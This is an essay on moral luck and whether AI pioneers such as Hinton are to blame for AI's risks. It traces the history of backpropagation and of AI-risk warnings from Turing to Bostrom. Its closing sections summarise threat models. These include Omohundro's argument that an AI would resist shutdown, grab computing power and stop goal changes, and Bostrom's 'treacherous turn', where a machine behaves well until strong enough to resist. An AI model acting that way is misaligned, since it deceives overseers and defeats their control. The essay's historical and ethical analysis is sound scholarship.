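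Rik Peels gives a similar example in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*. Two friends shoot at a target although they know that two girls are playing nearby. One girl comes out of the bushes, and one man's bullet kills her. That man is to blame for her death and for taking the risk, while his friend is to blame only for taking the risk. But they are to blame to the same degree, because they took the same risk. Swenson, in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, also accepts that luck can affect what we are responsible for but not how responsible we are.

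With this distinction, a critic can say that a famous pioneer has more to answer for than an obscure colleague without calling the pioneer a worse person. It is less clear what follows for Ruth. If the frauds don't make her more blameworthy, the main practical difference between her and Simon may be that the pensioners can demand an explanation from her but not from him.

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, David Enoch and Andrei Marmor try to explain why people seem worse when their actions turn out badly. They describe Arnold and Brian, who both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, but Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian's drive was a worse event than Arnold's in the way that an earthquake that kills many people is worse than one that kills few. That doesn't make Brian more blameworthy, since one earthquake can be worse than another even though nobody is to blame for either.

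Someone might reply that Brian is to blame for a killing and Arnold isn't. Enoch and Marmor answer that we are responsible for our actions only under certain descriptions. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented a cure that could have saved millions, but we would hardly hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths. We need a reason to blame him for a killing and not just for reckless driving, and pointing out that he killed someone assumes what we are trying to prove.

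Enoch and Marmor also distinguish between how blameworthy people are and how we should react to them. A court might have good reasons to punish Brian more severely, such as deterring other drivers. In real life, we rarely know exactly how recklessly two people drove, so Brian's accident may also be some evidence that he drove worse. Ruth and Simon were equally careless by stipulation, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Enoch and Marmor would say they are equally blameworthy, even if there are practical reasons to treat them differently. Kneer and Machery found in *No luck for moral luck* that most people who compare such a pair side by side also judge them equally blameworthy, which is evidence against Nagel's account of what we ordinarily think.

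Enoch and Marmor argue that moral responsibility for a result depends on how likely it was, given what the person could have known at the time. A catastrophe would therefore not increase the blame that AI researchers deserve for decisions they have already made. In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch takes this reasoning much further, arguing that if there is no moral luck there should be no legal luck, and eventually that plain luck should have no legal implications. Existing law is very different, since courts can make a careless person pay only if there has been an injury.

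### Taking more than one's share of responsibility

Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, agrees that equal fault deserves equal blame but finds this answer incomplete. *The Moral of Moral Luck* (Wolf 2001) compares two drivers who both neglected their brakes. One kills a child, and afterwards he has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and wants to do something for her family. The other reads about the accident in the newspaper, gets his brakes fixed and drives off without difficulty.

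If the two men are equally to blame, it seems they should feel equally bad. But we would be appalled if the man who killed the child got over it as easily as the lucky driver, and we would worry about the lucky driver if he had the nightmares. It also doesn't seem right for both men to feel something in between.

Wolf's solution is a virtue that she says has no name. People who have it take more responsibility for the results of their actions than an impartial observer would assign them. If they break a vase, they offer to pay for it even when it isn't clear they were at fault. This is partly generosity, but we expect the offer from the person who broke the vase and might be puzzled if a bystander made it. Wolf thinks people who care only about what they intended cut themselves off from the world, where people affect each other by accident as well as on purpose.

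On this view Ruth and Simon deserve the same blame, but Ruth should do more, such as helping the police detect cloned voices. She may also blame herself more than Simon blames himself without thinking she is more blameworthy, because no fault calls for an exact amount of guilt. Her friends should remind her how much of what happened was luck. Wolf warns that people can take too much responsibility. A scientist who apologised for all of modern AI would exaggerate both their contribution to it and their guilt.

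In his later work, Enoch treats taking responsibility as a power, and sometimes a duty, whereas Wolf treats it as a virtue. Just as we create an obligation by making a promise, Ruth can make herself answerable for the frauds by taking responsibility for them. If she has a duty to do so and refuses, she is at fault for refusing, which is entirely under her control.

Enoch's idea is useful because it would let us criticise an AI pioneer for shrugging off the results of his research, even if we couldn't prove what he could have foreseen in 1986. It implies that luck gives Ruth a duty that Simon escapes, but luck often gives people duties. A driver who comes across an injured stranger has to stop and help, even though drivers who took a different road don't.

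### Hartman's defence of moral luck

Robert Hartman argues that luck can make one person more blameworthy than another, so on his view Ruth is more to blame than Simon. He compares two corrupt judges who would both freely take a bribe. One receives an offer and takes the bribe, while the other never receives an offer. Hartman thinks the judge who took the bribe is more blameworthy, even though the difference between them began with luck.

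If luck in our circumstances couldn't affect how blameworthy we are, we would have to blame people for what they would have done in situations they never faced. Every researcher who would have published Ruth's method if they had thought of it would be as much to blame as she is, including those who have since left the field, which is hard to believe. But if luck in our circumstances can affect blame, it is natural to ask why luck in our results can't.

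One good answer is that only the judge who took the bribe chose to do something corrupt, whereas Ruth and Simon made the same choice and differ only in what happened afterwards. We can therefore agree with Hartman about the judges and still think Ruth and Simon are equally to blame. If they are, a catastrophe in 2040 would give the AI pioneers much more to grieve over and perhaps much more to repair, but it would not make their decisions in 1986 or 2012 more blameworthy.

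Critics can fairly point out that the pioneers have already benefited from good luck. As Nagel remarks, nobody gets a Nobel Prize for being wrong, however brilliant their reasoning. Neural networks succeeded partly because other people supplied fast chips and huge datasets, while researchers whose equally sensible ideas led nowhere won no prizes. It seems inconsistent for a scientist to accept praise for good results he only partly controlled but refuse all blame for bad ones.

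Using Enoch and Marmor's distinction, a scientist can accept a prize for the results of his work and still deny that bad results make him more blameworthy. A prize is a reaction to an achievement and has purposes of its own, such as encouraging research, so it doesn't measure how much moral praise the winner deserves. But a scientist who defends himself this way should not treat his prizes as a sign of moral merit.

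## Individual blame as the wrong question

Prakash reports that in May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times he consoled himself for his regret about AI with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". If that is true, it hardly matters how careful he was, because modern AI would have arrived without him. Others would set individual blame aside because thousands of people contributed to AI, or because it is more useful to ask who should act now.

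### Who else found backpropagation

The history of backpropagation is a good test of Hinton's excuse. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to trace an error back to every weight. Without it, a researcher could change one weight, see whether the error shrank, and then try the next. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski trained a network with 18,629 weights. Testing them one by one would take that many trials for a single round of corrections, while backpropagation needs one pass forward and one pass back.

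Several people worked this out independently. The dates below come mainly from *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and from *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews with the inventors.

- Seppo Linnainmaa described the method in 1970, in a master's thesis in Finnish. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and he did not mention neural networks.
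- Paul Werbos developed it at Harvard around 1971, used it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and described an application to neural networks in 1981.
- David Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985.
- David Rumelhart found it in 1982. He, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their famous paper in 1986.

Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015).

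Hinton agrees that he did not invent backpropagation. In 2020 Schmidhuber complained that the Honda Prize had credited Hinton with other people's inventions. Hinton replied that Rumelhart had found the method independently, long after people in other fields had. He claimed only to have shown clearly that it "could learn interesting internal representations", which made it popular (Synced, *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020). Schmidhuber was arguing about credit, but his point also applies to blame, since nobody can blame Hinton for inventing something that others had already invented. It does not settle whether someone else would have made the method popular.

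### "Anyway" and "as soon"

Hinton's excuse could mean that somebody else would have done the work eventually, or that somebody would have done it just as soon. The history supports the first claim much better than the second.

Werbos had the idea about 15 years before the 1986 paper and could hardly get anyone to listen. His Harvard committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a doctorate. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, refused to support him because biologists held that a neuron either fires or doesn't, whereas the method needs units whose output varies smoothly. In 1975 Werbos lent his thesis to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, who lost track of it among the papers on his desk.

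Hinton was slow to see the value of backpropagation. When Rumelhart told him about it in 1982, Hinton explained why it wouldn't work, then spent more than a year on a rival design called the Boltzmann machine. After that disappointed him, he asked his students to program backpropagation. They all refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

If Hinton had given up too, backpropagation probably wouldn't have been delayed another 15 years. A year or two is a reasonable guess. Parker and LeCun had published by then, and Sejnowski had tried the method after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983. He found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

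If backpropagation had become popular in 1988 instead of 1986, present-day AI might be no different. Researchers would still have had more than 20 years to get used to the method before Hinton's ImageNet result. Neural networks also had to wait for better chips and more data. In the 1990s a rival technique, the support vector machine, did better than backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, as Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

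The excuse that a technology was certain to arrive eventually is weaker when the chips and data are ready and only a few people are trying to build it. Suppose a laboratory is two years ahead of everyone else, and each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. By publishing, the laboratory could raise that chance by one percentage point. As with the Hand formula, blame depends on how much risk the researcher could have removed by holding back.

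Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done his work is also hard to reconcile with the story of lonely persistence for which people admire him. The fewer people believed in neural networks, the less likely somebody else was to do the work.

### George the chemist

Philosophers have usually discussed the "normal excuse" in connection with weapons. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD in poor health who can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older man answers that the work will go on without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with more enthusiasm.

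Utilitarians judge actions by their results for everyone, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job, which would help his family and slow the research. Williams doubts that this is the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises his two main objections. Utilitarianism makes George responsible for what other people do, and it is incompatible with his integrity because it requires him to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

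George thinks the work is wrong before he starts, but Hinton had no such objection to neural networks in 1986. The example therefore applies better to an engineer today who believes AI might kill everyone but joins an AI company because the other applicants are less worried.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He grants that a scientist who develops chemical weapons may be right that someone else would do it. But someone will always take a job as a hired killer too, and few of us would accept the excuse from him.

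Glover thinks the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", doesn't defeat the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. Described fully, the scientist's choice is to take a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If every qualified scientist did that in the same circumstances, nothing would get worse.

Glover prefers to look for side effects that the scientist has overlooked:

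- He could do useful research elsewhere, which the person who replaces him in the weapons laboratory might never have done.
- By refusing on principle, he may make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he plans to take the job and work slowly, he will have to deceive people for years, and he may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.
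- His refusal may help to start a spiral, in which each person who refuses makes the next refusal more likely, much as people who sell a falling currency frighten others into selling.

Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by taking the job. Some people would still refuse, on a principle Glover takes from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover admires such people but distrusts the principle, since they may be avoiding guilt themselves while someone else suffers for it.

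A hired killer is a poor comparison for a scientist who publishes a paper. The killer wrongs his victim no matter how many other killers were available. Publishing the 1986 paper wronged nobody directly, and could only have been wrong if it made some later harm more likely or made it happen sooner. So it matters much more in Hinton's case than in the killer's whether someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time.

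Even when each researcher can truthfully say that someone else would have done the same work, that excuse may not hold for all of them together. Suppose ten laboratories could publish a dangerous method, and each says correctly that if it held back, another would publish. Each is replaceable only because the other nine are willing to publish. If all ten agreed to wait, as Szilard asked physicists to do in 1939, they could change the outcome. A laboratory that never tried to reach such an agreement can't excuse itself just by saying that another would have published.

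### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of saying who is responsible for the result of a government policy when so many officials contribute to it. Even more people contribute to AI. People designed the chips, labelled the photographs and paid for the research, and companies and their customers then decided how to use the results. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how responsibility for even a single AI hacking tool is spread among the makers of the model, the makers of the tool and the people who use it.

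Thompson thought we should ask what each official contributed, what they knew, and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected both the idea that the person at the top should answer for everything and the idea that only the organisation as a whole can be responsible.

If we ask this about AI, we will often judge later decision-makers more harshly than the early researchers, because the later ones had more evidence and more control. A company can test a finished system and decide not to release it, and a government can pass laws.

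Sometimes, though, the same person contributed at several stages. Hinton can't blame other people for everything that happened after the 1986 paper he co-wrote, because he also founded a company with two of his students, which Google bought for $44 million in 2013, and he worked at Google for the next ten years.

A contributor might say instead that his own part was too small to matter. Glover has a good answer to this. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they return with guilty consciences, and this time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each bandit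 has done a hundredth of it.

The same arithmetic can be applied to AI. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together created a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, or 8,000 per researcher if divided equally. It would be absurd to blame each researcher as if he had killed 8,000 people, because their contributions were not equal, many of them were replaceable, and some could not have known about the danger. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large, so having only a small share does not by itself excuse a researcher.

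In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a more radical solution for harms that result from many actions, each harmless or nearly harmless by itself. He would make everyone who contributed fully responsible by default, whether or not they intended the harm or knew about it. He borrowed the idea partly from strict liability in law and partly from backpropagation. We start from the bad result and work back through the network of people who produced it. Floridi calls this "faultless responsibility", and its purpose is to change what people do. If they all know in advance that they will have to answer for the result, they have a reason to keep an eye on one another.

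Floridi assigns the whole responsibility to everyone. The obvious objection is that nobody feels bound by a responsibility that everyone shares. If forty tenants are all responsible for the light on the stairs, it may stay broken for months because each expects someone else to replace the bulb. Backpropagation avoids this problem by correcting each weight according to how much it contributed to the error, whereas Floridi's approach doesn't tell any individual what to do differently.

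The tenants can solve their problem by appointing a caretaker. Similarly, a laboratory can make one person responsible for deciding whether a system is safe to release, and a conference can require authors to discuss how people might misuse their results. Hardly anyone in AI had such a job in 1986, so it is harder to blame individual researchers for not doing it, though they might have suggested that somebody should.

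### Responsibility for what happens next

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, argued that for some injustices we should worry less about whom to blame. Her best-known example is clothing made in sweatshops. People who buy cheap shirts haven't done anything unusual or illegal, but they help keep the system going. Young thought they share a responsibility to change the system, which they can meet only by acting together. In her view, how much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, how strong their interest in change is, and how easily they can organise with others.

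Young thought blame was appropriate for people who commit identifiable wrongs, such as a factory owner who locks the fire exits. But she thought that blaming people for taking part in a large system makes them defensive, and that picking out a few culprits lets everyone else feel innocent.

In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that if people have a duty to act from now on and do nothing for ten years, they have failed in that duty, and it seems strange to say that we still mustn't blame them. Forward-looking responsibility therefore turns into ordinary blame over time if they don't act. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun may owe nobody an apology for what they did in 1986, but people can fairly ask what each of them has done since he had good reason to worry.

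Work on the duties of AI experts usually bases those duties on knowledge and position rather than past fault. Experts understand the technology better than other people, and some are well placed to influence it. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had both advantages in 2021, when she told the US Senate that the company knew its algorithms were doing harm. One programmer may be unable to see how a whole system will affect society, so it can make more sense to assign the duty to the profession collectively. But experts who take on this duty gain even more influence, and knowing how an AI system works doesn't entitle anyone to decide what it should be used for.

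### Whether pioneers have a special duty

Many people would expect Hinton to do more to warn the public about AI than an equally famous expert who contributed nothing to it. Knowledge and position can't explain this difference, because both experts have them. One reason is that Hinton's fame and some of his money come from AI research. Another is that he helped to create the danger, which may give him a duty to help even if he wasn't at fault. Similarly, under American product law, a company that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to warn its customers, even if it couldn't have known about the danger at the time of the sale.

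The American botanist Arthur Galston believed that a scientist's responsibility does not end with publication, and that a scientist who cares about the results should stay involved to the end. In the 1940s he studied a chemical that made soybeans flower earlier, and noticed that too much of it made their leaves fall off. Military scientists later built on his work to develop the defoliants that American aircraft sprayed over Vietnam. Galston campaigned against the spraying and helped persuade the government to stop it.

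Repairing harm is harder than warning of it, because nobody can take back a published idea. Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses Mikhail Kalashnikov, the Russian who designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946. In old age he was distressed to see people use it to kill civilians, and he calmed himself by remembering that he had designed it to protect his country. Rifles rust, but anyone with the materials and skills can keep making new ones from the design. Forge thinks Kalashnikov's only consolation would be to tell his story to young scientists and urge them never to do weapons research in peacetime.

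An AI pioneer is in a better position than Kalashnikov, because people are still deciding what to build. He can advise governments, work on safety or teach students to take the risks seriously. He may have to give something up to do this, as Hinton did when he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Later warnings can't change how blameworthy a researcher's earlier decisions were. If a speeding driver knocks down a cyclist and then stops to give first aid, he is still to blame for speeding. We would think much worse of him if he had driven away, because that would have been a second wrong. Similarly, a researcher who gives warnings in 2023 avoids the fault of staying silent in 2023, but anything he did wrong in 2012 is still just as wrong. If later warnings could cancel the blame, a researcher could knowingly act wrongly and plan to clear himself by giving warnings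 afterward.

Advocacy can still be a good reason to treat someone less harshly. People often forgive those who admit a mistake and try to put it right, and courts may give them lighter sentences. Advocacy may also be some evidence of past conduct, since a researcher who gives up a comfortable job once he sees a danger is less likely to have knowingly ignored it for years.

It shouldn't matter much whether the advocacy succeeds. By 1945 Szilard knew that Germany had no atomic bomb, so his reason for pressing for an American one was gone. Forge writes that in June of that year Szilard and other scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. Szilard had done what he reasonably could to prevent the bombings, though by then the decision was up to other people.

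## What the warnings said from 1950 to 2016, and who heard them

It is unfair to blame researchers for ignoring a warning that appeared after they did their work, or one about a different danger. Critics who say AI researchers ignored the warnings therefore have to check the content and date of each warning. People have warned about intelligent machines for almost as long as electronic computers have existed, but later writers often quote one famous line and leave out the rest.

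### Turing and the remote danger

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest warnings in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. Most of the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), argues that a computer with the right program could behave like a brain. Near the end, he asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if they stayed in charge by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel greatly humbled. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

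In another talk from about the same time, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. Scholars disagree about how serious he was, and some think he was teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He said that programmers don't have to understand what their instructions will lead to, any more than a gardener has to understand germination. He didn't explain how a machine would get power over people or suggest any precautions. He favoured trying to build a thinking machine because it would help people find out how they themselves think.

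### Wiener, Samuel and the genie

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a much more detailed warning in a lecture in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that scored each possible move on factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. The program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had "completely effective control" of it.

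Wiener thought such machines could cause disaster in two ways. One was speed. People might be able to understand everything a machine did, but only long after it acted. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he reacts.

The other was obedience. If a factory owner tells a machine to make as many bottles as possible, the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story Wiener retold, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's most serious example was a computer that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire and "not merely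 a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except for occasional malfunctions, it puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". In his view, anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

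Samuel explained his view further to a Fortune journalist. In *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he said the program beat him because it had a perfect memory and enormous speed, and did in seconds a dull analysis that would have taken a person years. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he thought people would stay on top, because they would first have to show the programs how to do this, which would require a still better understanding of the process.

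This is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will rebel, but it doesn't answer Wiener. The bottle machine has no will and causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also worry Hinton, whose imaginary system decides to get rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide.

Samuel admitted one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the brain, with connections that strengthened when it succeeded, might act independently of people. The Perceptron, a simple neural network built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was an early example of this approach. Samuel thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build such a machine, because nobody knew enough to copy the brain. He guessed that the chance was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand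 thinking better, and that this understanding would also help them control the machine.

Burck also cited an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per brain cell and 1 cent per connection. That total is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections for each give about $10 billion, less than half of what the United States spent on the Apollo programme. A reader of Fortune in 1964 could thus have learned that neural networks were the only way to build an independent machine, and concluded from a leading expert's view and the mistaken estimate that building one that way was almost impossible.

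Wiener was less alarming in his last months. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He thought robots would take over only if people left everything to them, and that machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". He suggested that the military build a computer to show what would happen if nuclear weapons were launched, and when not to launch them, rather than one to decide when to launch.

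Most scientists could have found these warnings easily, since they appeared in a leading journal and a popular news magazine. But the people best placed to judge them were often unimpressed. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. Twenty-one years without a disaster is weak evidence against a warning that gave no date. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had underestimated computers in 1952, when he thought they could not store and process information, which became their main job.

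Burck's response in Fortune was more complacent than Samuel's. Two other authors had warned in Science that military computers might react too fast for the officers who were supposed to make the decisions. Burck granted that they had a point, but wrote that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people would not overlook them, an argument that would apply to any published warning.

### Good's intelligence explosion

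I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a different mechanism in a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

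Good also guessed when somebody would build such a machine. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not to happen before 2000, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

People often quote Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. As Gizmodo points out, they tend to leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the opening sentence of his 1965 article, where he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so a researcher who took his advice would have worked faster. Good had already written in a 1959 lecture at IBM that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination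 of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people, but he did not say how.

Good's 1965 article was among the reading for a conference in Italy. Much later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, started from his argument and described an institute that exists to prevent an intelligence explosion from ending in catastrophe.

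### Ten men at Lake Como

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting. Powell reconstructed it from archives and corrected an earlier history's claim that McCarthy had refused to go.

Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the conference. Besides McCarthy, he brought Cordell Green, Peter Landin and Alan Robinson from universities, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, was the only member from outside the field and came as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, attended, but the villa's director counted her among the wives and she is not in the written outline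 of the meeting. The director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Green's outline lists the risks that the group discussed:

- People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions.
- They might lose control because they could not understand complex systems.
- Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs".
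- Democratic governments might become tyrannical through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people.
- Countries might enter "cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

They also discussed remedies. Governments could monitor access to large databases, and researchers could write programs designed to understand other programs. But McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the conclusion they all signed was very cautious and did not call for action. In it, they said that computing was already having increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree".

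Powell thinks the claim that it was too early was disingenuous. The group speculated freely for five days, and McCarthy's reason for waiting was itself speculative. He planned to tell the conference that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. His caution also looks odd given his earlier timetable. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

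Powell gives more weight to money in Michie's case. The British government had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research, and Michie knew that the report would threaten his funding. In April 1971 he was planning a meeting about threats to humanity, titled "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By June 1972 the title referred to "social implications", and the group's report devoted about as much space to benefits as to risks.

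The timing fits Powell's explanation but doesn't prove it, since a fair discussion of any technology would include its benefits. Powell argues that the group's faith in its own research and its concern about funding both shaped the conclusion it signed. She adds that more research is needed to find out how the two combined in each participant. Concern about funding also explains Michie's conduct less well than his colleagues'. He proposed a two-year study, tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and planned an undergraduate course on the subject. If he had cared only about his grants, he would have let the matter drop. Balfour told him that the others had shown "rather little support".

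Michie had also asked each participant to fill in a questionnaire on the first and last days, and he sent the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of those who answered expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Michie published the results in Nature in 1973. About half of those who replied thought there was a negligible risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Most of the rest called the risk "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

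The question about a takeover gave no date and didn't define "substantial", so the answers can't be turned into probabilities. They are still evidence against the idea that hardly anyone in the field had considered loss of control. If the sample was typical, about half of the computer scientists working in or near AI in 1972 would not have dismissed the risk as negligible.

Powell argues that many of the group's predictions came true, but through methods its members had not considered. They worked on symbolic AI, in which people write rules for a computer to follow, and the harms came later from neural networks. This makes it harder to blame them for carrying on. If all ten had given up their research in 1972, they would have stopped work on a technology that didn't cause the harms. They might have done more good by studying how governments use databases, because they could have done that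 without guessing how AI would work.

### Forecasts that failed

Another reason for early researchers to distrust warnings was that so many predictions about AI had been wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

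Some early AI researchers are judged unfairly for their supposed blunders. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied saying it, and the article also got Turing's first name wrong. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs like driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers.

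Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because they had learned from these failures. By 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take "five to 500 years". A researcher who began a career in the late 1970s would have heard from older colleagues that it was foolish to give dates.

They were right to distrust the dates, but a wrong date doesn't refute the reasoning behind a warning. A computer did beat the world chess champion, as Simon predicted, but in 1997, thirty years later than he expected. Wiener's argument about the bottle factory would be just as good even if machines took 500 years to become powerful.

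### From Bill Joy to the AAAI panel

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the next famous warning in Wired magazine in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He worried most about things that can copy themselves, because one mistake or one malicious person could then do unlimited damage. He thought that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as in 2000, enough to make intelligent robots possible.

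Joy raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up some lines of research, according to Dixon's *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (2000). Kurzweil (2000), an inventor whose optimism about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Joy's article reached a very large audience, but it gave neural network researchers little help in deciding whether their own work was among the research to give up.

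Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a more exact account in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper for a small conference on general AI. He argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and stop people from changing its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this. For example, a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play better. This explained why a machine without malice or ambition might try to gain power, which Turing's warning had not done. Omohundro did not say when such systems might arrive, and few people outside the small community interested in general AI would have read his paper at the time.

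In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not on the panel. The panel reported that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about losing control of AI on a large scale, but thought it worth doing more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. The New York Times covered the meeting that July, so this advice from the field's own professional association was public.

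### Bostrom, Ng and five practical problems

The article *Mocking AI Panic* places modern fears of AI in a tradition going back to Butler and Turing. It quotes four prominent scientists, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". The same year, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which turned the arguments of Good and Omohundro into a book that sold widely.

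Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to resist. If that could happen, good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety. He was deliberately vague about dates and wrote mainly about the distant prospect of superintelligence.

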